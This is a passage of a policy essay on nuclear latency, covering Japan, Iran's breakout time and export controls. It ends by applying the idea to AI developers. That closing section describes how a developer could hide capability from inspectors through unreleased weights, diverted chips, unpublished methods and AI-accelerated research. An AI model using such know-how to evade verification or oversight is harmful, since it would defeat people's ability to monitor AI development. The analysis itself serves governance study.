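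- In deterrence by delayed attack, a state threatens to build a weapon after a war has started and then use it. Fuhrmann's example is Japan, which might have time to arm during a long conflict with China or North Korea.
- In deterrence by doubt, a state lets others wonder whether it already has a weapon. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, feared that Iraq might have a nuclear device. It had none.

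A threat to build nuclear weapons is easier to believe than a threat to use them, but it is milder and works only on a government that would object to their being built. In 1973 Spain showed US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger a study concluding that it could build a bomb quickly. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, reads this as a demand for more American protection. He notes that President Donald Trump has previously endorsed a Japanese bomb. If that became American policy, Japan could no longer pressure Washington with the prospect of building one.

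Delay is the main weakness of latent deterrence. An attacker may not think far ahead, may expect to win before the victim can arm, or may care less about consequences that are years away. In 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union overran Poland in little more than a month, and Fuhrmann doubts that any non-nuclear country today could build a bomb in time to stop such a conquest. If Japan needs a year or two to build a first usable device, its latency could deter only an enemy that expected a long war.

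A state that carries out the threat also risks sanctions and the loss of allies, and it cannot use the threat again. Hinting at a bomb may also provoke the attack the state fears.

Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, argues that latent deterrence is most likely to work when a state can make fissile material, can reassure others that it is not bent on building weapons, and has high stakes in the dispute.

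A country that has the means to make fissile material needs less time to build a bomb. An active programme also prompts other governments to consider that it might build one. In the early 1980s Belgium could perhaps have built a bomb as quickly as Argentina, but its reprocessing plant had closed in 1974 and nobody seems to have worried about a Belgian bomb. Other governments did worry about Argentina, which was working on enrichment.

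A threat to build nuclear weapons is believable when the stakes are high, as they would be if Japan were invaded. Nobody could have expected Japan to build them in response to Russian military aircraft briefly entering its airspace in January 2006.

Reassurance matters because a threat to arm includes a promise not to arm if the other side holds back. A rival that expects the state to build the bomb anyway gains nothing by holding back and has a reason to strike first. Fuhrmann calls a programme "restrained" unless the country's leaders have decided to build a weapon, have made it a high priority with broad domestic support, and do not intend to reverse course. A state can therefore openly consider building a weapon and still count as restrained.

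In August 2026 Fuhrmann repeated his view that Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are particularly well placed to benefit from nuclear latency. All three can make fissile material, and few observers think any of them has a weapons programme. They fit his conditions well, but that doesn't show that latency has worked for them. All three are also American allies, which is a simpler explanation for why nobody has attacked them.

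The most direct evidence about Japan comes from a conversation in which Joe Biden, then vice-president, told China's leader, Xi Jinping, that Japan could have nuclear weapons "virtually overnight" if China did not help to restrain North Korea. So at least one senior American thought Japan's latency was worth mentioning, but it is much less clear whether it changed Chinese policy.

### Threats and promises in bargaining

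Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, studied states that used their latent nuclear capability to obtain concessions. Such a state has to persuade others that it will build weapons if it is refused and will not build them if it gets what it wants. Each step towards a bomb makes the threat more believable but also gives others more reason to doubt the promise.

Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that a state bargains best when it has just acquired enrichment or reprocessing technology, a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much. Before that point, nobody takes its threat to build a bomb seriously. If it goes much further, it has to accept more burdensome limits and inspections before anyone trusts its promise, and a mature programme is hard to stop. North Korea was willing to give assurances in 1994, when its programme was small, but by 2007, after it had tested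 a bomb, it was reluctant to disable the programme.

Japan is one of Volpe's main cases. He writes that in the 1960s it played up the prospect of going nuclear to persuade the United States to return Okinawa, which American forces had held since the Second World War. Japan's promise of restraint was believable partly because political coalitions in Tokyo came to depend on the country staying non-nuclear. The United States returned the islands in 1972, five years before the Tokai reprocessing plant started up. This timing fits Volpe's claim that a little latency can be enough, but latency may also have contributed little, since Washington may have had other reasons to settle a dispute with a close ally.

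Volpe and Fuhrmann disagree about whether it helps a state to be closer to a bomb. Fuhrmann thinks it does, provided that the state can reassure others. Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates deterrence from bargaining. A state that wants to deter an attack can keep its plants and need only convince others that it won't arm unprovoked. A state that wants something in return for restraint usually has to give up or open up part of its programme, and the larger the programme, the more it loses by doing so. Japan's large plutonium stock might therefore make China more cautious without giving Tokyo much to bargain with. Japan has also already promised not to build weapons and accepted the IAEA's most extensive inspections, so it has few assurances left to offer.

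### When latency provokes an attack

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Many took place during wars that had started for other reasons. Israel, however, was not fighting Iraq when it launched a surprise attack on the Osiraq reactor in 1981. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes only, and it was under IAEA safeguards. Israel attacked because of what it thought Iraq would do later, which inspectors could not rule out.

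The raid destroyed the reactor but may have increased the long-term danger. Miller notes that Iraq afterwards acquired enrichment technology largely without the outside world's knowledge. By the 1991 war, Iraq was probably only a few years from a basic weapons capability.

Every non-nuclear state that Fuhrmann lists as attacked had an undemocratic government, and he finds that attacks are much more likely between countries with a history of violent conflict. Japan, which is not among the cases he describes, has a violent history with China and Korea, but it is a democracy, and an attack on its plants would probably mean war with the United States. Iran had neither protection, and Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025, two months after Fuhrmann judged it technologically well placed but too little trusted.

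### What the statistical tests found

Case histories can show that latency sometimes mattered, but researchers tend to study dramatic cases. Statistical tests compare latent states with all other states. Fuhrmann and Tkach found what they called preliminary evidence that latent states were less likely to be targets in militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

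Mehta and Whitlark's *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017) used a different design and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Latent states were targets of violent disputes about as often as other states, and they were no better at getting their way through threats. They were also more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves.

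The two results could both be correct. Latency might deter rivals from making minor threats, which would lower a count of all disputes but not a count of violent ones. Both studies also average over very different countries. If latency protects states like Japan and endangers states like Iraq under Saddam Hussein, the average effect could be positive or negative, depending on which countries and years a researcher includes.

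Fuhrmann's 2024 book uses statistical models and 20 case studies to compare restrained programmes with unrestrained ones. Fuhrmann reports that states with enrichment or reprocessing plants and a restrained programme had fewer crises, and their rivals' foreign policies moved closer to theirs. Their adversaries were less likely to build nuclear weapons, and the United States stationed more troops in those that were its allies. States with similar plants and an unrestrained programme had less reliable deterrence and risked preventive attacks and arms races.

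This plausibly explains why the earlier studies disagreed, but states don't adopt restraint at random. A government with few enemies has less reason to decide to build a bomb, so a calm neighbourhood could explain both the restraint and the small number of crises. It is also unclear whether American troops arrive because a latent ally worries Washington, or the ally stays latent because the troops are there. Comparing the same country before and after it opens a plant controls for lasting differences such as geography, but not for a new danger that may have prompted both the plant and the troops.

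More data would be of limited help, because the dataset has only 31 latent countries, many of them observed for decades, and an attack that latency prevented leaves no record. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* concedes that earlier studies may not show cause and effect, and predicts that the benefits "may be small and inconsistently obtained". The evidence for provocation is stronger, since bombed reactors are easy to count and the attackers often explained their reasons. For Japan, no test can separate the effect of its plutonium from that of its alliance with the United States.

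### If every state were only latent

Some advocates of disarmament have argued that latency could replace nuclear weapons. In *The Abolition* (1984), the American writer Jonathan Schell proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them. He argued that any state that cheated or invaded another would face rearmed opponents, and that foreseeing this would deter states from trying. Michael Mazarr developed the idea in the 1990s under the name "virtual nuclear arsenals". He thought it had enormous potential but admitted that the thinking was too rudimentary to make a final case for it.

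Critics find the arrangement dangerous. The British strategist Michael Quinlan wrote that it would require long-sighted wisdom everywhere in the world, which it would be imprudent to count on. The economist Thomas Schelling warned in 1962 that a disarmed state might start a war for fear that its opponent would rearm first. In a 2009 essay, *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?*, he argued that perhaps a dozen countries would keep plans to rebuild their weapons at very short notice and to strike one another's nuclear plants. Any crisis could set off a race, because whoever got the first few weapons could use them to stop the others.

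A simple timetable helps test the two positions. In the first case, two disarmed states can each rebuild a weapon in twelve months, and one starts in secret. The other notices after a month, starts at once, and finishes one month behind. In the second case, both can rebuild in one month. The cheat finishes just as the other state notices, and the other state again finishes one month behind.

When the two states are equally capable, the cheat's lead is the time it takes to detect the cheating. Being closer to a weapon does not shorten that lead, but it changes the warning time, which is eleven months in the first case and zero in the second. If the honest state needs six months longer than the cheat to rebuild, the lead grows by six months.

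Schell's argument about cheating is good if the states are evenly matched and detection is quick. A one-month lead is worth little against an opponent that will certainly catch up. Schelling replies that the opponent might never catch up, because the cheat could use that month to destroy the opponent's plants. States could protect their plants by hiding or dispersing them, but that would make it harder to verify that everyone had disarmed.

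Schell also wanted latency to deter conventional invasions. The timetable does not show that this requires a shorter rebuilding time than keeping a false alarm from starting a race. A state that might be overrun needs to be able to rebuild its weapons within weeks, but governments need months to check what is happening and negotiate.

There has never been a disarmed world to study, but some pairs of rivals have come close to a bomb at the same time. India, which had tested a device in 1974, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, according to Fuhrmann. Pakistan considered attacking Indian plants in 1984. Both countries now have nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil also had enrichment programmes, and Miller counts both as having pursued weapons, but neither built any. India and Pakistan had fought three wars since 1947,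 while Argentina and Brazil had been at peace for more than a century. These are only two pairs, and both had nuclear-armed powers backing them or nearby, but they suggest that mutual latency is stable mainly between countries with little need to deter each other.

Schelling's argument is therefore stronger in the case that matters most, a crisis between enemies. Schell's scheme would be safer if every state were far from a bomb, but then it would do less to deter invasion. It would also have to include countries that never had weapons. Sagan cites an argument by George Perkovich and James Acton that the nuclear powers are less likely to disarm completely if many other states can enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. On that view, Japan's plants make it harder for the nuclear powers to give up their weapons, even if Japan never wants any of its own.

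## Ways of limiting latency, and their record

Governments have tried to limit latency since soon after the first atomic bomb was built. They have proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants, refused to sell the technology, and negotiated over how long one country would need to break out. None of these methods tightly constrains Japan today.

### International ownership

In early 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson headed a committee on how to control atomic energy. Its advisers, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, began with the simplest scheme, in which countries would run their own plants, promise not to make weapons and admit inspectors.

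The advisers concluded that this could not work. The same plants can supply both power stations and bombs, so inspectors would be looking for a change of purpose, which might leave no trace until it was too late. Countries would also build plants partly to avoid falling behind if the promises broke down. The advisers also expected that an agency that only inspected would fail to attract good scientists and would end up knowing less than the engineers it was checking.

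The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make weapons material. Countries could still operate research reactors and use radioactive isotopes under its licence. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. A government could still seize the plants on its own soil, but everyone would see it happen, and its rivals could seize plants too. The plan would therefore have left countries with some latency, but it was meant to guarantee warning time.

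The advisers were too hopeful in assuming that the authority could "denature" plutonium by mixing in isotopes that would make it unsuitable for weapons, and then lend it out safely. The American government's later statement about reactor-grade plutonium contradicts this assumption.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a modified plan to the United Nations in June 1946. It added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and it let the United States keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union, which was secretly building its own bomb, wanted existing weapons banned and destroyed first, and it refused to give up its veto. A UN commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan got no further. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

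Nobody tried the scheme, so its failure is weak evidence about whether international ownership would work. The parties disagreed about who would disarm first and who could punish cheating.

Smaller versions do exist, such as the enrichment company Urenco, most of which Britain, Germany and the Netherlands jointly own through state and private shareholders. Partners in a shared plant can watch one another, so one government would find it hard to redirect the plant quietly. But shared plants can spread knowledge. In the 1970s A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist at a Dutch firm working for Urenco, took centrifuge designs home, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Carlson notes that Urenco and its Russian competitor Tenex now supply enrichment plants only as "black boxes", which keep the technology hidden from the customer.

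Mohamed ElBaradei revived the idea at the IAEA. In February 2005 an expert group that he had appointed set out five options, from the mildest to the most ambitious:

- Suppliers would offer long-term fuel contracts and leases, with government backing.
- The IAEA would help guarantee fuel supplies, perhaps with a fuel bank.
- Owners of existing national plants would voluntarily convert them to multinational ownership.
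- Groups of countries would build new plants jointly.
- If nuclear power expanded greatly, whole regions would share their fuel-cycle plants.

Governments acted mainly on the milder options. Russia set up a fuel reserve in 2010, and in 2019 the IAEA stocked a fuel bank in Kazakhstan with enough low-enriched uranium to load one large reactor. Japan, Brazil and other owners of national plants kept them. A fuel bank removes one excuse for building a plant, but a government that wants a weapons option can decline to use the bank.

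Carlson still considers multilateral control the only sure remedy for latency and hedging. The plutonium Japan keeps in Britain and France shows part of the benefit, since it adds little to Japan's ability to break out. A multinational plant on Japanese soil would give weaker protection, because Japan could expel its partners.

### Refusing to sell

After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on common guidelines. The guidelines call for special restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. One condition of sale is that the buyer has an additional protocol.

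The United States also writes restrictions into its bilateral nuclear agreements. In one from 2009, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory. American officials called this commitment the "gold standard". The customer gives up little as long as it can buy fuel abroad.

Refusal has a mixed record. Miller recounts that the United States obstructed sales to five places in the 1970s. Three of them, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan, later enriched uranium anyway, and Pakistan built weapons. The other two, South Korea and Taiwan, never built full-scale plants, but both depended on American protection, so Washington could threaten to withhold much more than equipment. Carlson points out that a refusal affects only the item requested, not the rest of the programme, and does little against a country that buys on the black market or makes its own equipment.

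Exporters can also relax their conditions. In July 2026 the United States signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that, according to The Straits Times' *US, Saudi sign civil nuclear power deal* (2026), permits enrichment and reprocessing, unlike its agreement with the UAE. American companies would reportedly build the enrichment plant after technical and regulatory reviews. Saudi Arabia has not adopted the additional protocol. A day after the signing, President Trump said that the deal would depend on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel. Congress also had to review the deal, and *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* (de Guzman, 2026) explained that members could oppose it for fear of a regional arms race.

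A plant that Americans built and ran would be harder to misuse than one the Saudis had designed. But the UAE's agreement lets it ask for new terms if the United States gives a neighbour better ones, so an exception for one country can undo a restriction that another has already accepted.

### A minimum breakout time for Iran

The 2015 agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, let Iran continue enriching uranium but aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough for one weapon. The Congressional Research Service describes this interval, called breakout time, as an unclassified stand-in for Iran's wider weapons capability that American officials found useful for setting negotiating goals.

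Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). To turn a feed F into a product P and waste T, all in kilograms, a plant has to do this much work:

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)).

The letters p, t and f stand for the share of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. The table uses a waste share of 0.3%. One weapon's worth is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. The agreement left Iran with 5,060 old centrifuges for enriching uranium, with a combined capacity of about 5,000 SWU a year.

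| Starting material | Uranium fed in (kg) | Work needed (SWU) | Time at 5,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,060 | 5,400 | 13 months |
| Iran's permitted stock at 3.67%, then natural uranium | 4,600 | 4,400 | 11 months |
| Uranium at 3.67% only | 740 | 1,900 | 4½ months |
| Uranium at 20% only | 130 | 510 | 5 weeks |
| Uranium at 60% only | 42 | 130 | 9 days |

The official figure of a year falls between the first two rows. These times are idealised, since a real plant would lose some output and need time to rearrange its machines.

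Three limits together produced the result. The cap on centrifuges limited how fast Iran could enrich uranium. The cap on its enriched stock, 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas (about 200 kg of uranium), meant that Iran could get only about a quarter of a weapon's worth from material it had already enriched. The 3.67% limit restricted how far that stock could be enriched. With the same centrifuges but an unlimited stock at 3.67%, the breakout time would have been less than five months. Before the agreement, Iran had around 19,000 centrifuges installed and a much larger stock, and American officials put its breakout time at two to three months.

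The table also shows why enriching uranium for power-reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Making one weapon's worth from natural uranium means processing about six tonnes, most of which the plant discards early on. Enriching to 3.67% takes 64% of the total work, to 20% takes 90%, and to 60% takes about 98%. A larger plant shortens all the times in the table proportionally, which is how Carlson gets two days for the million-SWU plant that Iran had spoken of building.

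The limits took effect in January 2016, and the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was observing them. In May 2018 Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits in July 2019, stopped the agreement's extra monitoring in February 2021 and started enriching uranium to 60% that April. By May 2025 American military intelligence thought Iran would need "probably less than one week" to produce enough uranium for a weapon.

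On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, mainly because Iran had not adequately explained nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. Most of the sites were connected with work done years earlier. Iran had broken inspection rules that apply whether or not the limits agreed in 2015 do. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, later said that at the time the agency had no information about a systematic programme to build a weapon.

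The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. Over twelve days, Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working.

In the autumn, Britain, France and Germany used the agreement's "snapback" procedure to restore UN sanctions. The procedure was designed so that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the sanctions' return, a limited version of what Baruch had wanted in 1946. The sanctions returned as intended, but Iran still did not comply.

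The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum in June, as Davenport (2026) reported in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. Iran repeated its promise not to develop nuclear weapons. The United States and Iran agreed that, at a minimum, Iran's enriched uranium would be diluted in Iran under IAEA supervision. They also agreed to negotiate the rest within 60 days, which they could extend by consent. Fighting resumed two weeks after the announcement, though talks continued. Trump suggested he would accept a 15-year suspension of enrichment. Iran was open to a suspension but wanted a shorter one.

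The talks had produced no settlement by November. Iran's security chief insisted that no enriched uranium would leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). In December Trump was expressing doubt about the negotiations, judging by the title of the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

Politics caused the collapse; the limits were working when the United States left the agreement. Iran then broke them openly, one after another, and the estimated breakout time took nearly three years from the first breach to fall to a week. Other governments had plenty of warning but failed to agree on a response.

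The deal also had weaknesses that would have mattered even if the United States had stayed in it. The limits on capacity and stock were due to start expiring in January 2026, after which the breakout time would have shrunk lawfully. The one-year estimate covered only declared plants, although American intelligence thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. The deal also could not undo what Iran learned from running more advanced centrifuges. American officials said that if Iran had returned to the limits after running them, its breakout time would have been less than a year.

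Another problem was the work a weapon requires besides enrichment. In 2015 American intelligence thought Iran would need about a year for this work and could do it while producing the uranium, so the total was still about a year. A country that had secretly done this work first could have a weapon soon after producing the uranium.

Bombing removed most of Iran's known enrichment capacity, and officials on both sides say Iran has not resumed enriching. But the bombing also left inspectors without knowledge of the stockpile. Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that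 the United States and three European governments complained in November 2026 that the IAEA had lost track of the material for a year and a half.

That makes the uninspected Isfahan plant important. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. Even a hidden plant with a tenth of the capacity that Iran had under the agreement could turn some of the 60% stock into enough material for a weapon in about three months.

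A similar limit would be much harder to apply to Japan, which already has weapons-usable material. To stay a year away from having enough for a weapon, Japan would have to hold less than 8 kg of accessible plutonium. The 2015 agreement avoided this problem by barring Iran from reprocessing for 15 years.

### Banning work on the weapon itself

Section T of the agreement covered steps toward a bomb that have little to do with nuclear material. It banned Iran from using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices and from developing explosively driven neutron sources, which can help start a chain reaction. Iran also needed approval from the agreement's Joint Commission before working on two kinds of equipment with some civilian uses: explosive systems with several detonation points, which could compress a bomb's core, and high-speed cameras and X-ray equipment suitable for studying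 such explosions.

These rules addressed the gap that Weiss had found in the NPT, which does not clearly prohibit research on weapons. They had no expiry date and would have placed almost no burden on a purely civil programme. For a country like Japan that already has the plutonium, a ban on preparing the rest of the weapon is one of the few limits that could increase the time needed to build a bomb without reducing the stockpile.

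Such a ban is hard to verify, because a simulation can run on an ordinary computer and scientists also study explosives for mining and conventional weapons. In 2017 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said that the agency had only limited means of verifying Section T, and Russia argued that verifying it was not the agency's job. Carlson thinks that a combination of suspicious activities can reveal a weapons programme even when each has an innocent explanation, but that requires someone to notice several of them first.

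There is little evidence about how well the ban worked. In 2024 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. Later assessments omitted this statement, though that does not prove Iran had started. A ban like this is still worth having, because if inspectors or spies find such work, governments can object without first having to argue about its purpose.

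### Tests of civil need

Carlson proposes judging in advance whether a nuclear programme is really peaceful, and lists nine warning signs. He writes that any one of them should prompt questions and that a combination should cause serious concern. The right-hand column applies them to Japan.

| Warning sign | Japan |
|---|---|
| Enrichment or reprocessing out of proportion to the power programme | Disputed: Rokkasho at full output would separate three times what four reactors burn |
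| Stocks beyond civil needs | Present |
| Illicit purchases | None known |
| Plants or operations well suited to making weapons material | Partly: two fast reactors, one idle and one closed |
| Safeguards violations or poor cooperation | Clean record, despite the accounting errors at Tokai |
| Apparent work on weapons | Little public evidence |
| Nuclear-capable missiles | No ballistic missiles, but growing long-range strike forces |
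| A tense region or another strategic motive | Present, though the American alliance reduces the motive |
| Military involvement in the civil programme | None known |

Carlson wrote that Iran would have failed every test in 2015. Japan clearly shows two of the signs and arguably three more, so the list separates the two countries but doesn't clear Japan.

To judge need, he cites the general industry view that a national enrichment programme makes economic sense only if it supplies at least 20 reactors, which requires about 3 million SWU a year. He finds it hard to justify any new reprocessing plant before fast reactors are established, because recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors is uneconomic and brings little benefit for waste management. Rokkasho would not meet that standard if Japan proposed it today.

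The harder question is who would decide. Carlson suggests that the Security Council could review enrichment and reprocessing programmes and order unacceptable ones to end. But the five permanent members could veto action against themselves and friendly states. Iran also continued its programme for nine years in defiance of the Council. Japan's government decides for itself what counts as a need, and its rule that all plutonium must have a specific purpose has not kept the stock small.

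Approval can also go out of date, and Carlson concedes that closing a plant after it has run for years would be much harder than refusing it at the start. A limit on stocks would help because it applies every year, whatever the government planned when it built the plant.

### Unequal treatment and the case of South Korea

South Korea has 26 power reactors, enough to meet the size test for an enrichment plant. It joined the NPT in 1975 and ratified its additional protocol in 2004. Yet under an agreement first concluded in 1974, it needs American approval to enrich uranium, while Japan already enriches uranium and has advance American consent to reprocess spent fuel.

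South Korea asked for both rights when the two governments renegotiated the agreement, but the new text, signed in June 2015, granted neither. Requests would go to a joint high-level commission, which allowed the United States to keep refusing them without ruling out later approval.

The difference is partly historical. Japan already had a working reprocessing plant when it obtained advance consent in 1988. South Korea had pursued nuclear weapons in the 1970s, until American pressure stopped it. In 2004 it admitted that its scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without telling the IAEA about either. These episodes are reasons for caution, but they are old. Carlson sees no serious suggestion that South Korea's intentions are anything but peaceful, though he notes that some of its politicians have advocated a weapons option.

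The United States promised to support South Korean enrichment and reprocessing after a summit between Trump and President Lee Jae Myung in October 2025. Formal negotiations on the summit agreements began on 2 June 2026 (Park 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines as Seoul steps up peninsula defense*). In July the South Korean news agency Newspim reported that working-level talks on enrichment and reprocessing rights were moving much more slowly than expected.

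The Saudi deal came the same month and caused resentment in Seoul. The Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) asked why a country without an additional protocol should get terms that Washington withheld from a treaty ally. It said Seoul reportedly wanted authority comparable to Japan's. It also claimed that South Korea had consistently complied with safeguards, which overlooks the undeclared experiments.

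By November progress was still uncertain. In *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval*, Bahk (2026) quoted Frederick Fleitz, a former American security official, as saying that the two presidents' commitments on submarines and other issues "seemed to have stalled". Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and a former South Korean vice defence minister expected the party's non-proliferation advocates to seek further constraints. Seoul is pursuing submarine fuel through a separate military agreement, so it may settle the fuel issue before the dispute over civil enrichment.

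Other countries have the same complaint. *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary by Alvin Chew for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that denying newcomers enrichment would be unjustifiable when Japan and other non-nuclear states already have latency. Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, so many countries have a genuine reason to want another supplier. Chew also thinks reducing a country's desire for weapons matters more than limiting its latency.

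Carlson replies that each additional latent state adds risk, however good its reasons. In 2015 he counted ten states outside the nine nuclear-armed ones that had demonstrated enrichment or reprocessing. Suppose, for illustration, that each such state has a 2% chance of breaking out in a decade, independently of the others. The chance that at least one breaks out is then 18% with ten states and 33% with twenty. The chances are unlikely to be independent, because a breakout by one country would frighten its neighbours, and those with plants could respond quickly. Carlson warns that hedging by several states could turn into a real arms race.

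Another reason for caution, from Chew's own commentary, is that some small reactors now under development will need uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%. If more countries produce and store that fuel, more of them will start close to the 20% row of the Iran calculation, and those with enough centrifuges could produce a weapon's worth of uranium within weeks. Chew recommends stronger safeguards and closer scrutiny of countries' intentions, though those intentions can change.

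The complaint about fairness is sound, but it does not justify giving newcomers enrichment plants. Governments could remove the inequality by giving South Korea what Japan has, or by making Japan accept limits that also apply to South Korea. The second option would add less risk but is much harder, because Japan already has the plants and the plutonium, and Washington has little leverage left over a programme it agreed to in 1988. If the United States keeps granting rights country by country, the next applicant will be able to cite both Japan and Saudi Arabia as precedents.

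## What latent capability would be for an AI developer, and how quickly it could be used

Japan's latency consists mostly of nuclear material and plants that inspectors can examine. A licensed AI developer would also have buildings full of chips, but much of its latent capability would be information, which is quicker to use and easier to hide.

### Chips, weights and methods

A developer uses the same chips to serve customers, train and test stronger models, and run safety research, as Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that a developer working at full speed puts half its computing capacity into making models more capable and 5% into safety, which leaves 45% for customers. If it moved the customers' share into capability research, that research would have 1.9 times the compute. Extra compute brings diminishing returns. In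 Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so progress would be about 1.4 times as fast.

Switching chips from serving customers to training might take a developer only hours or days. Training a very large model from scratch requires fast links between chips, which some of the data centres that serve customers may lack. But developers now do much of their training by letting a model attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that succeed, and producing those attempts is nearly the same work as answering customers. Outsiders would notice if a developer cut off all its customers, but might not notice if it diverted a tenth of the chips that serve them.

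Developers can also add capacity quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $5 billion on short-term compute, turning a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It also had $895.4 billion of compute commitments.

The weights of the best permitted model are the closest equivalent to separated plutonium, because a developer can start training from them at once. That model may be well ahead of anything on sale. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses data on Anthropic's models in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors). Counting only the released models, one can argue that progress has been steady apart from one jump, but the acceleration is plain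 when the internal models are included. An inspector who tested only public products would misjudge the level of capability from which a breakout would start.

A developer can also get more capability out of weights it already has. *DeepSeek-R1*, a January 2025 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reported that reinforcement learning raised a model's success rate on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. Letting the trained model answer each question many times, and taking the most common answer, raised the rate to 86.7%. DeepSeek later put the training at about 198 hours on 512 chips, roughly 4% of the computing time it had spent on the underlying model. Today's models have already had much more of this training, so another jump of that size may be unlikely. But a model could still pass an inspection and be considerably more capable a week later, and the extra training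 would barely count toward a limit on training compute.

A developer can give a model tools or more computing time without further training. Engineers can connect it to a code interpreter or a laboratory database within days, and the developer can let it work longer on each problem as soon as there are chips to spare. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do. His figure is offhand, but even a much smaller ratio would mean that tests under ordinary conditions understate what the developer can do.

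Developers also know methods that they have not published. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could speed up other developers. If a few pages of findings could do that, the underlying methods, which engineers remember, are also latent capability. An inspector who counts chips and tests models would not see a method that staff had tried on a small scale and set aside, but staff could still use it in the next training run.

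### AI that does AI research

The last component is the models' own contribution to research, which could speed up every other part of a breakout. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

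METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evaluators are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that they found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of this, but the direction is still fairly clear because the evaluators had access to internal data and were not paid by the company.

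OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has given a similar account of its own research. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. According to figures released in November and reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models.

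Models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This weakness would slow a project that relied on AI alone. It would matter less to a licensed developer that broke out, because its researchers could still decide what to try and leave much of the work to the models.

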